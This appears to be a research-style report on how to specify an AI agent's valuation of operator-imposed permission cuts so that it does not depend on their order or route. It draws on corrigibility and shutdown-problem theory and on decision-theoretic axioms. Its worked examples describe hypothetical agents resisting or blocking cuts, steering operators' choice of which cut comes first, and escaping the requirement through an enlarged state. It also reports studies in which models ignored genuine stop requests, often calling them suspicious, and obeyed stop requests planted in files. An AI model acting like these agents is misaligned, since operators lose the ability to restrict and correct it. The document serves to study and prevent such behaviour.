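# Specifying an AI agent whose attitude to restrictions does not depend on the route by which they accumulate

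## Restrictions, routes and how an agent values them

An AI agent is a program that works at a task over many steps and selects its own next action, such as searching the web, running code, editing a file or sending a message. An operator decides which kinds of action the agent may take, and can withdraw a permission while the agent is working. An authorised withdrawal is a *restriction*, or *cut*. The *permission set* is everything the agent may do or use at a given moment. A *route* is the sequence of cuts, with their order, sizes and timing, that leads from one permission set to another. Different routes can have the same start and end. For example, an operator can remove two tools together or one at a time, in either order. *Path independence* is the requirement that the agent give the same value to all routes with the same start and end.

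Few publications treat sequences of partial cuts directly. The closest body of theory deals with a single total cut, the off switch.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem the form in which later authors discuss it. They call the wider goal corrigibility. A corrigible agent cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have incentives to resist. Such an agent must meet at least four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates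 must be corrigible too.

An agent can have an incentive to resist shutdown without any instinct for survival. Most of this theory models an agent as an expected-utility maximiser. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives, so disabling the switch serves the objective. Russell says this is true of "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer stresses the qualification, because one could also give an AI the goal of being shut down. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalised the intuition by proving sufficient conditions under which an agent's best policy tends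 to keep its options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines that argument and attributes the incentive to the structure of the problem. Many models represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so an agent that enters it can never reach any other state.

None of this proves that every agent will resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that if respect for human wishes is among them, defying a request to stop may be worse by its own standards. A request also carries information, since the people making it may have seen a danger the agent missed. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found that seven recent models mostly obeyed stop requests, though none did so in every scenario.

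For a designer the task is to find a utility function U that removes the incentive at its source. Soares and colleagues set five conditions:

1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to bring a press about.
4. U gives it reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
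5. Otherwise the agent maximises its normal utility function, the programmers' first and possibly flawed statement of what they want.

In the obvious construction, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, U is the normal utility function. If they do, U assigns a fixed value *c* to shutting down and a lower value to anything else. This construction fails because, as Soares and colleagues prove, the agent will give something up to make a press less likely if *c* is too low, or more likely if *c* is too high.

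An invented example shows how narrow the range is in which the agent prefers honest work. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button, a press is worth *c*, and the chance of a press is one half. A deceptive action lowers that chance to one tenth but uses up 1 unit of work. Honest work then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* and deception has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so the agent prefers deception whenever *c* is below 7.75. If provoking a press also uses up 1 unit of work and raises the chance of a press to nine tenths, the agent prefers provocation to honest work whenever *c* is above 10.25. As manipulation uses up less work, both thresholds approach 10, where shutdown and continued work are worth the same to the agent. This is why the 2015 paper turned to *indifference*, the condition that a press leaves the agent's total expected utility unchanged, and to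 correction terms that compensate the agent for the press.

That paper gives no utility function that meets all five conditions. The later paper *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method that satisfies all of them except the condition on successors, and an extension for that one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a small set of values that meets all five, even where the agent sees only part of its environment and can replicate itself.

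### From the off switch to partial cuts

Soares and colleagues studied their shutdown button as a small model of correction in general, and did not expect anyone to attach it to a real machine. They described shutdown as a brute form of correction. Companies now use agents that can be corrected in gentler ways.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a control system that stands between an agent and the company systems it acts on. One component checks each step of the agent's work against its permissions, and four others carry out the decision on the network, in the identity system, on the machine and in the data store. The system can intervene in six ways, whereas older systems can only allow or deny. The relevant one here, Narrow, takes the agent's current execution state and a list of capabilities to remove. The agent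 then continues from where it was with a strict subset of its capabilities, which every later check uses. In Tallam's example, an agent selects a tool with broader access than the current step requires, and the system removes the surplus for the duration of that call and lets the call proceed.

A cut can also leave a tool in place but limit the targets it can reach or the parameters it accepts, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) calls fencing and distinguishes from revoking the tool. Cuts can also depend on the agent's own conduct. In the design of *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent's authority may shrink when evidence about its behaviour no longer supports the autonomy it holds, although the prototype did not test this. Such an agent has some influence over which cuts come and when, so its attitude to them has practical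 consequences.

Enforcement is automatically independent of the route by which restrictions accumulate. Tallam computes an agent's effective capabilities as the intersection of all the capability sets along the chain through which it received its authority, and the order of intersection does not affect the result. Removing web access and then code execution leaves the same set as removing them in the reverse order. But the architecture governs action and leaves the behaviour of the underlying model outside its scope, so two agents with identical permissions may still differ in how they evaluate the loss of one. The chain also stays on record, so identical permission sets can have different recorded histories.

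### States, rewards and values

To say how an agent values a cut one needs a few terms from the theory of sequential decision making, for which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives the usual definitions. A *state* is the situation at one step, described in enough detail for the agent to choose what to do next. An *action* is one of the things it can do there. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. After an action comes a *reward*, a single number that scores that step, and then a new state. The *return* from step *t* is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

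G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The *value function* gives, for each state *s*, the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows policy π:

V_π(s) = E[ G_t | s_t = s, π ]

Reward is given for a single step, and value is a forecast of the reward to come. A restriction may lower the agent's value even if it carries no penalty, because it removes later chances to earn reward.

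In this scheme, permissions are part of the state. The permission set determines which actions are open to the agent, and a cut is a change of state that the operator makes. The agent "resists" a cut when the action with the highest expected value is one that makes the cut less likely to take effect. Any cut, however small, raises the same question as the off switch, because losing a permission can leave the agent with worse options. An agent with web access and code execution can always leave the web alone, so it can do at least as well with both as with code execution only. As long as holding a permission does no harm in itself, a cut can lower the value of the agent's task or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

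The value of a state also includes only future reward. Any reward the agent received before a restriction, or between two restrictions, is part of the return on the whole history but not of the present state's value.

### An agent with two permissions

Suppose an agent has web access and code execution, and its remaining work is worth 10 units. Of these, 4 need only web access, 3 need only code execution, 1 needs both and 2 need neither. The agent can still do work worth 6 with web access alone, 5 with code execution alone and 2 with neither. The diagram shows the four permission sets with their values, and each arrow is a cut in permissions.

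```
                   web + code: 10
                 ↙       |       ↘
         cut code        |        cut web
             ↙           |           ↘
       web only: 6    cut both    code only: 5
             ↘           |           ↙
          cut web        |        cut code
                 ↘       ↓       ↙
                     neither: 2
```

Three routes lead from the top to the bottom. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the agent finishes no work between cuts.

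| Route | Value at each stage | Loss at each cut | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web access first | 10 → 5 → 2 | 5, then 3 | 8 |
| Code execution first | 10 → 6 → 2 | 4, then 4 | 8 |
| Both at once | 10 → 2 | 8 | 8 |

The total loss is the same in every row, but the share due to each cut depends on the route. Losing web access accounts for 5 of the total if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, because the earlier cut also eliminates the unit of work that needs both permissions.

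### How the route can affect the agent's response

Even if every route lowers the agent's total by the same 8 units, its behaviour can still depend on the route, because it also depends on how the agent uses these values. Suppose that the agent can block any one cut with effort worth 6 units, and that it considers only the cut it currently faces. If it would lose both permissions at once, it blocks the cut, because accepting leaves it with 2 and blocking leaves it with 4 (10 less 6). If it would lose only code execution, it accepts, because accepting leaves it with 6 and blocking leaves it with 4. When the second cut arrives, it accepts again, because accepting leaves it with 2 and blocking leaves it with 0 (6 less 6). Whichever permission goes first, the agent accepts separately two losses that it would block if they came together.

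An agent that accepts restrictions in small steps but resists them when they are imposed all at once is hard to trust, even though an operator might find the stepwise route convenient for restricting a difficult agent. Someone who tests the agent with small restrictions and sees no resistance will conclude that it accepts restriction in general. They will discover their mistake in an emergency, when there is no time to restrict it in stages.

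Foresight changes this pattern but does not remove it. Suppose the agent expects a second cut to follow the first with probability *q*, and suppose that blocking the first cut also prevents the second. Accepting the loss of code execution is now worth 6 − 4*q*, so the agent blocks that cut if *q* exceeds one half. Accepting the loss of web access is worth 5 − 3*q*, so the agent blocks that cut if *q* exceeds one third. At *q* = 0.4, the agent blocks the first cut if the operator starts with web access but accepts it if the operator starts with code execution, although both sequences, if completed, leave it with the same restrictions. The agent also has a motive to influence which cut the operator makes first, which borders on the manipulation that corrigibility rules out.

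The agent may resist a first cut even if that cut does not make its work less valuable. An operator might begin by closing a settings page that contributes nothing to the agent's work but is the only place from which the agent could block a cut. The work is still worth 10 afterwards. If the agent expects the loss of both permissions to follow with probability *q*, accepting the change is worth 10 − 8*q* and blocking it is worth 4, so the agent blocks it when *q* is above three quarters. Cautious operators, who begin with the mildest measure available, would therefore meet the strongest opposition at the outset. Thorstad remarks that a stop request carries information. Similarly, a mild cut can be evidence that harsher ones will follow, and the agent may respond to that evidence.

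In all these cases the final permission set was worth 2. A utility function could instead make the set's value depend on the route, so that the same set was worth 2 after a single cut but only 1 after two. Changing the agent's forecasts would not remove this kind of route dependence, because it comes from how the agent values the final state. An agent that resisted every route from 10 to 2 equally would still be path-independent, so an operator who wants the agent to accept its restrictions has to specify that separately.

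## Deciding what must not depend on the route

A specification that asks for path independence has to name the thing that must stay the same. At least five requirements could pass under that name, and an agent can meet some of them while it violates others:

1. *Order*: the same cuts, made in a different sequence, receive the same evaluation.
2. *End value*: the final state has the same continuation value, which is the utility the agent expects from then on, given its present state and its forecast.
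3. *Total*: the amounts that the agent's evaluation charges for the cuts along a route add up to the same sum.
4. *Ranking*: the agent puts the possible permission sets in the same order of preference, whichever route it has taken.
5. *Conduct*: the agent resists on every route or on none, and does the same things once it has arrived.

Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 with both web access and code execution, 6 with web access alone, 5 with code execution alone and 2 with neither. Losing both permissions reduces the value by 8 in either order, but the loss at each step depends on which goes first. If code execution is removed first, the value falls by 4 and then by another 4. If web access is removed first, it falls by 5 and then by 3.

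Requiring only that the order of cuts not matter covers the fewest cases, because it compares only routes that consist of the same cuts. Suppose the agent's evaluation adds a fixed penalty of 1 for every cut, on top of the value lost. Cutting web access first then gives a total of 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 10, and cutting code execution first gives 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10. Cutting both at once gives 8 + 1 = 9. The order makes no difference, but the agent still has a reason to get its operator to merge the two cuts, and would give up anything less than 1 unit of work to do so.

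The end value in this case is 2 on every route, because the extra penalty applies at the cuts and does not affect the final state. End values can differ for two reasons. The utility function may lower the value of the final state because of its history, as it did from 2 to 1 in the earlier example. The agent may also have learned from the route. If two cuts in a row lead it to expect a third with probability one half, and a third would end its work altogether, the final state is again worth 1. A designer will usually want to forbid the penalty for history but let the agent learn from it, so the specification should compare end values under the same forecast of further cuts.

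The requirement should also compare routes that lead to the same state, including the work already done and not just the remaining permissions. If the agent keeps web access long enough to finish the 4 units of work that need only the web, it loses nothing when that access is later removed. Its total loss is then 4 units instead of 8, because it has already earned the other 4. The agent should take this difference into account. A requirement on totals therefore has to either hold the work done between cuts fixed or count earnings together with losses.

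The agent's ranking of its options can depend on the route even when the end value and the total do not. Suppose the agent has lost both permissions and expects neither back, and the operator then offers to restore one. For the agent's work, web access is worth 6 units and code execution 5, so the agent should choose web access. Now suppose the utility function adds 2 units for restoring whichever permission the agent lost first. The agent still chooses web access if it lost that first, at 8 against 5, but it chooses code execution if it lost that first, at 7 against 6. Conversely, if a second cut lowers the value of everything still open to the agent by 1 unit, the end value changes but the ranking and all later choices stay the same.

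### Equal values, unequal conduct

The agent makes a separate yes-or-no decision about whether to resist each cut, so its conduct can depend on the route even when the total loss and end value do not. For example, suppose an agent resists any single loss above 4.5. It resists if web access is removed first, a loss of 5, or if both permissions are removed together, a loss of 8. If code execution is removed first and web access second, each loss is 4, so it never resists. All three routes have a total loss of 8 and an end value of 2.

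With a threshold of at least 5 but less than 8, the agent would accept both stepwise routes and resist the single cut, as did the agent that could block a cut for 6 units of effort. An agent treats the three routes alike only if its threshold is below 4 or at least 8. In the first case it resists at some point on every route, and in the second it never resists.

Current models also comply at different rates depending on how and when they are asked to stop. Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests with several wordings into recorded developer conversations. Across seven models, 2.7% of responses to a plain order to stop were non-compliant, compared with 0.3% when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. On a benchmark of software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% early in the conversation to 1.2% late in it. This is only indirect evidence of route dependence,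 because a nearly finished task is a different state from a task just begun, and an agent told of a cancellation learns that nobody needs its work any more.

Requiring the same end value and ranking on every route is enough if the designer only wants the agent's view of the final state not to depend on the route. If the agent can influence which restrictions it faces, the totals must also match, because otherwise it will steer towards the route with the smallest total loss. Conduct needs a separate requirement, because none of the others guarantees that the agent will behave the same way on every route.

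### Equal totals need a linear response

Suppose the agent's evaluation assigns each cut a penalty f(x) that depends only on the loss x. The table shows the total penalty for three choices of f.

| Route | Losses | f(x) = x | f(x) = √x | f(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web access first | 5, then 3 | 8 | 3.97 | 34 |
| Code execution first | 4, then 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 32 |
| Both at once | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 64 |

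Under the square, an operator could lower the total by splitting one large cut into many small ones. Splitting a loss of 8 into a hundred equal cuts, for example, reduces the total from 64 to 0.64. The same split raises the total tenfold under the square root, from 2.83 to 28.3, so there a single large cut gives the lowest total.

If every way of dividing a loss is to give the same total, f must satisfy

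f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for all losses x and y that together do not exceed the agent's whole value. Mathematicians know this as Cauchy's functional equation. It forces f to be linear under very mild conditions, and for an agent's losses the proof is short. Dividing a loss into n equal parts gives f(x) = n·f(x/n), so a loss of m/n times x must carry exactly m/n times the charge. That settles every rational fraction of the largest possible loss. Now assume that f is never negative, meaning that the agent's evaluation never scores a loss as a gain. Then f(x + y) is at least f(x), so a bigger loss never carries a smaller charge. Any irrational fraction lies between rational ones as close to it as we like, which leaves only one possible charge for it. Hence f(x) = cx for some constant c.

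Wright and Weigert (2019), in *Gleason-type Theorems from Cauchy's Functional Equation*, proved the general result for a finite interval. They wanted the theorem for quantum theory, but it also suits an agent that cannot lose more than it has. They showed that an additive function f is linear if it has an upper bound, has a lower bound, is continuous at zero, or is measurable, which excludes only functions too irregular for ordinary integration. According to the history in *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it* (2010), Darboux had already shown in the nineteenth century that f is linear if it never decreases. Non-linear solutions exist only if we assume the axiom of choice, so no one is going to build one into an agent by accident, and *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls it "not too dangerous" to assume that every additive function is linear.

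The result holds only if every division gives the same total, but in practice an agent may face only a few divisions. An agent whose response is 2 for a loss of 3, 3 for a loss of 4, 4 for a loss of 5 and 6 for a loss of 8 gives all three routes in the table a total of 6. Its response isn't linear, but only a finer division would show this.

The other limit is that f depends only on the size of the loss. Suppose we instead take the square root of the value of each *state* and score each cut by the difference it makes. Cutting web access first then gives (√10 − √5) + (√5 − √2). The middle terms cancel, so every route totals √10 − √2, or about 1.75. A non-linear attitude is therefore compatible with equal totals as long as it applies to the agent's state and not to the size of each step. A number attached to each state in this way is a *potential*.

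### Cuts too small to matter

If indifference is transitive, requiring an agent to be indifferent to every small cut in its permissions is no weaker than requiring it to be indifferent to the total loss, though it may look weaker. Let S₀ be the full permission set and S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ the sets that remain after each cut. If the agent is indifferent between S₀ and S₁, between S₁ and S₂, and so on up to Sₙ, it is also indifferent between S₀ and Sₙ. An agent that minds the total loss must therefore mind at least one of the cuts.

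The argument applies to cuts made one after another, not to cuts tested singly from the full set. A permission set is worth as much as the best plan it still allows, so losing a tool that has a good substitute does not lower the set's value. Suppose either of two search tools is enough to do work worth 4. Removing one leaves the value unchanged, but then removing the other lowers it by 4. A tester who removes each tool in turn, restoring it before trying the next, finds the agent indifferent both times and learns nothing about the effect of losing both.

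A set of options can also be worth more than its best member when the agent doesn't yet know what it will need. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options and later pick one item from it. In his model, a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, but the union of two sets may be strictly better than either. Suppose the agent's next job is equally likely to need web access or code execution, and is worth 6 with the right tool and nothing with the wrong one. Each permission alone has an expected value of 3, and the two together are worth 6. So a cut can lower the set's expected value even if it removes a permission the agent would never have used.

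Economists have long doubted that indifference is transitive in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still clearly prefer the first to the last. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) formalised this with semiorders, in which one option ranks above another only if the difference in utility is large enough to notice, and smaller differences count as indifference.

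An AI agent could end up with such preferences just by rounding. Suppose an operator lowers the value of the agent's state from 10 to 2 in twenty cuts of 0.4. If the agent rounds each *loss* to the nearest whole number, it registers a total loss of 0, while a single cut from 10 to 2 would register as 8. If it rounds the value of each *state* and then subtracts, each small cut registers as 0 or 1, and the total is 8 by either route.

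Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, gives a harder case with the same structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes in full. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1000. Once a week the person may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but can never permanently go back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each move seems worthwhile. But the top settings are excruciating, and someone who reached them would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. The person can therefore follow their preferences at every step and still end up somewhere they find unacceptable.

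The agent that rounds its losses can be exploited in the same way. If it is offered 0.1 units for each cut of 0.4, it accepts all twenty cuts, gaining 2 units and losing 8. An operator might find such an agent convenient, but so would anyone else with access to its permissions. The agent also still strongly prefers 10 to 2, so it has strong reason to resist if it ever compares its starting position with its final one.

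Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that the puzzle as Quinn tells it is contradictory. If no step changed how the person felt, the person would feel the same at setting 1000 as at setting 0. At least one step must therefore make a difference, if only to the probability of feeling a given level of pain. This holds even if the person can't detect small differences, just as a meter that reads only whole kilovolts still has to jump from 0 to 1 somewhere. They also consider a version in which each step hurts a little more but the money always seems to outweigh the pain. They explain this by noting that people who compare two similar options tend to ignore the dimension on which the options are nearly alike and decide on the other, so they disregard the pain at every step until it has become enormous. Voorhoeve and Binmore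 think a rational person would revise these preferences on seeing where they lead.

Tenenbaum and Raffman instead trace the problem to what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. Staying reasonably free of pain is plausibly one, and so is staying able to do a job well. An agent can lose that ability through a series of cuts even if no single cut is decisive. On this view, assessing each step separately isn't enough, however exactly the agent measures it.

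Voorhoeve and Binmore's reply is the more useful of the two for a designer, who can choose how the agent compares states. If the agent assigns a number to each state and compares the numbers, its indifference is automatically transitive. Its indifference may not be transitive if it judges each cut only against the situation just before it, and specifying that it is "indifferent to small cuts" would then leave open its attitude to the large cut they add up to.

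### Path independence, indifference and obedience

An agent can meet all five requirements without accepting its restrictions, because it can assign low utility to every restricted state and resist all routes equally. Indifference is a stronger condition. If no cut changes the agent's total expected utility, the total loss is zero on every route and therefore equal across routes, but losses can be equal without being zero.

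Obedience is a separate matter, because an agent can comply with a cut that it ranks as a loss if something else in its utility function counts for more. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives deference to humans its own term, separate from the task reward, with strict gaps in weight that keep the task reward from outweighing it. Such an agent could lose 8 units of task value and still comply. If it complies with every authorised cut, it behaves the same way on every route, however much task value it loses.

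Indifference also does not guarantee obedience. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent that is indifferent to whether a shutdown signal gets through. The agent has no motive to block the signal or to protect the mechanism, so it may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. Armstrong concludes that indifference must be combined with more active measures.

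Thorstad illustrates obedience with a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. Without an order, the dog would rather eat it than not. Once its owner tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. The dog's taste needn't have changed, because eating or dropping the thing after an order is a different history from doing the same without one. This complicates path independence, since an obedient agent has to care about at least one fact of its history, which is whether someone entitled to give the order gave it.

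### Cuts that nobody authorised

An operator may withdraw web access and code execution from one agent, and an intruder may do the same to another, leaving both with identical permissions. We would still want the second agent to raise the alarm, but a specification that required the same response to all routes would forbid it. This is the most serious objection to path independence, since the route is often the only difference between the two situations.

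Armstrong builds the distinction into the agent. The paper is about changes to an agent's values, which raise the same problem. Its agent is indifferent only to changes made in the way its program prescribes, and Armstrong wants it to resist illegitimate ones. The guidelines for Anthropic's model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), contain a similar exception. When the people giving instructions are no longer legitimate, Claude's priority on safety no longer implies that it should support their efforts to oversee and correct it. Even then, Claude should act as its legitimate overseers would want.

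Biyani and colleagues planted stop requests in files and query results that models read during their tasks, 32 for each model. The models should have carried on, but they had no way to check where a request came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. Fable 5 and Qwen were worse, however, at obeying genuine stop requests. Without a way to check the source, Qwen failed to comply with 47.5% of these and Fable 5 with 23.0%, compared with 4.0% for Gemini. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to doing well on both measures, with 6.7% non-compliance and 5 wrongful stops.

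The natural reply is to limit the requirement to *authorised* routes. The agent must evaluate any two of these the same way if they have the same start and end, and separate rules govern all other cases. The operator can still cut permissions in any order and in pieces of any size, and the agent can still notice an intruder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes corrigibility in terms that fit this reading, as accepting the authority of the agent's principals (the parties it answers to) to revoke, narrow or override what it may do.

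The narrowed requirement works only if "authorised" has a definite meaning, and the law provides little help. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Perez treats who may stop what as a question of institutional design, which installing a technical switch does not settle. Even an escalator's red button, which anyone may press, can fail because nobody presses it in an emergency or somebody presses it without cause.

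A specification must also state who decides whether a given cut was authorised. If the agent decides, it can escape the requirement by declaring any unwelcome route illegitimate. Biyani and colleagues gave models a tool for verifying the signature on a request, and on one benchmark the models still called the request suspicious in 38.6% of non-compliant responses, mostly without using the tool. That doesn't prove bad faith, but it does make an agent's own suspicion a poor criterion. An external check works better. With the tool available, non-compliance on that benchmark fell from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen and from 23.0% to zero for Fable 5, though it rose slightly for DeepSeek, to 8.5%. The planted requests came in runs without the tool, so these figures don't show how well it protects against impostors.

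Verification alone doesn't produce obedience either. In the recorded developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine.

The specification also needs a rule for mixed routes. Suppose the operator removes code execution and an intruder then removes web access. The agent should report the second removal. If the operator investigates and decides to leave web access off, that removal becomes authorised, and the agent should then value its situation exactly as if the operator had made both removals. To do this, the agent has to know whether each removal is now authorised, but it doesn't need to know the order in which they happened.

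## Deciding what the agent may remember

An agent's logs usually record the route by which it lost its permissions, and the agent can often read them. A specification of path independence must therefore define which facts about the past may affect how the agent values its present situation.

A utility function is a *Markov utility* if its ranking of possible futures depends only on the present state, and *history-dependent* if the ranking also depends on how the agent reached that state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) worked out the form a Markov utility must take in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*.

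### Memorylessness and additivity

They start from the classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a person compares *lotteries*, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Four conditions guarantee a utility function whose expected value reproduces the comparisons:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
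- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the comparison unchanged.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The utility function is then unique except for its zero point and its unit.

For Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh an outcome is a *trajectory*, a finite sequence of states and actions. The four conditions alone would let every trajectory have its own unrelated utility, so an agent might need its complete past to choose its next action. They therefore add an axiom of *memorylessness*. For any trajectory τ that ends in state s, and any lotteries L and M over trajectories that start from s,

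τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M

Here ≿ means "is at least as good as", and the dot joins a past to a future. The agent ranks its futures from s as it would if it had started there. This forces the utility into the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where t is a single transition, τ now stands for whatever follows it, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. The proof is short. The agent ranks futures in the same way with t in front of them as without it, so the two sets of utilities can differ only in zero point and unit. The reward r(t) is the shift in the zero point and m(t) is the change of unit. Neither affects a choice among futures, because both apply equally to all of them. As long as the utilities of endless trajectories converge, some optimal policy therefore looks only at the current state.

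Such an agent can still prefer one route to another. Suppose each cut carries a fixed penalty of 1 unit, which is a reward of −1 with a multiplier of 1. The agent then ranks its options the same way on every route, but it would still rather lose both permissions in one cut than in two. The memorylessness axiom applies only to comparisons between futures that follow the same past, so it doesn't limit comparisons between different pasts.

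The multiplier can make an agent's choices depend on how it expects to lose permissions in the future. Suppose each cut halves the weight of all later work, and the agent can spend 0.75 units now on preparations that will let it do 2 extra units of work after it has lost both permissions. If it expects to lose both in one cut, the extra work counts for 1 unit and the preparations are worthwhile. If it expects to lose them in two separate cuts, the extra work counts for only 0.5 units and the preparations aren't worthwhile.

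A stronger axiom, *additivity*, rules this out. Take two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in s, lotteries L and M that start from s, any other lotteries N and K, and any probability p. Then

p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. In other words, the past may not change how much the agent would give up elsewhere to get L instead of M. The multiplier must then be 1, which leaves the ordinary sum of rewards, u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ). A discount factor is a multiplier below 1, so an agent that discounts gives less weight to the work at the end of a route with more steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh keep discounting within the additive form by treating it as a chance that the process ends at each step.

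Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, derived both forms from a single axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ, which may depend on the event. The axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ is fixed at 1, and to memorylessness if γ can be any non-negative number.

The penalty of 1 unit per cut also satisfies additivity, since it is an ordinary negative reward. Only Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, rules it out.

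### Why "Markov" is not enough

An agent might take one point off the value of its remaining work for each cut it has undergone, using a counter n to keep track. With neither permission, its work is worth 2 − n, which is 1 after a joint cut and 0 after two separate ones. It can also abandon the work and write a handover note, which is worth 0.5 however many cuts there have been, so it keeps working after the joint cut and writes the note after two separate ones. If the state consists only of the permission set, this utility depends on history and violates memorylessness.

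Adding the counter to the state makes "neither permission, one cut" and "neither permission, two cuts" different states, each with its own fixed ranking of futures, so the utility is Markov. The agent behaves exactly as before, but it now satisfies path independence, because that requirement only compares routes that end in the same state, and these routes now end in different states.

The same step works for any utility function. Bowling and colleagues show that if rewards may depend on the whole history h, one can define the reward for a transition t as

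r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history. Any preferences that meet the four classical conditions can therefore be represented by a sum of rewards without a further axiom. Bowling and colleagues add one because computing such a reward generally requires remembering the entire past.

Engineers often enlarge the state in this way on purpose. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that changes internal state when certain events occur and gives rewards that depend on that state. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, so the machine must record which metal it collected. This is just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms work. *Reward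 Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) does the same by adding the machine's internal state to what the agent observes. The cut counter is a reward machine too. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest putting more of the past into the state when a goal isn't memoryless. That is good advice for getting an agent to learn the goal, but it would also let an agent meet a specification of path independence while its attitude still depended on the route.

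### Fixing a summary of the history

To close the loophole, a specification has to name everything the state may contain. Let g(h) be a summary of the history h, and U(h) the agent's continuation value after h. The requirement is

U(h) = U(h′) whenever g(h) = g(h′)

If the agent's ranking of its options must also not depend on the route, the equality has to hold for every plan open to the agent, not just the best one. Every agent meets the requirement if g(h) is the entire history, but if g(h) is the same for all histories, the agent must value every situation alike.

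*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) instead starts with an agent's preferences and finds the smallest memory they need. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them under every common plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any common next step. A designer can fix g first and then reject any utility function that needs more memory than g keeps. The counter agent needs n, so it fails this test if g leaves n out.

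The condition about the next step is needed because two histories can give the same present value but different values after another cut. Suppose an agent ignores its first two cuts and takes off a point for each one from the third onwards. If it expects no more cuts, it values its work equally after one cut and after two. But a further cut takes off a point only in the second case. So g must be a summary that the agent can update from g's previous value and the latest event.

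For the restrictions in this report, g must include the relevant facts about the world, the permissions, their authorisation, and a forecast of further cuts. The facts about the world include the work already done, which the agent needs to know to continue. But the world also contains logs, and if g includes those, the utility function can depend on the number of cuts they record. The designer therefore has to list the features of the world that matter to the task. This is laborious, and the agent's evaluation will leave out anything the designer forgets.

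Including permissions has smaller drawbacks, and they condense the history a great deal. With ten permissions there are 1,024 possible permission sets, but 102,247,563 routes from all ten to none if the operator can remove any group of them at each step. The main risk is describing permissions in too much detail. Whether an operator removes a tool or blocks its access to everything, the agent can do the same things. If g lists tools by name, the agent may value the two situations differently, so g should describe what the agent can do.

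If the agent's memory also records whether each loss was authorised, each permission can be held, lost legitimately, or lost without authority, so ten permissions allow 59,049 combinations. The more serious problem is that whoever sets these labels can change how the agent values its situation, which is a reason to have an external check set them.

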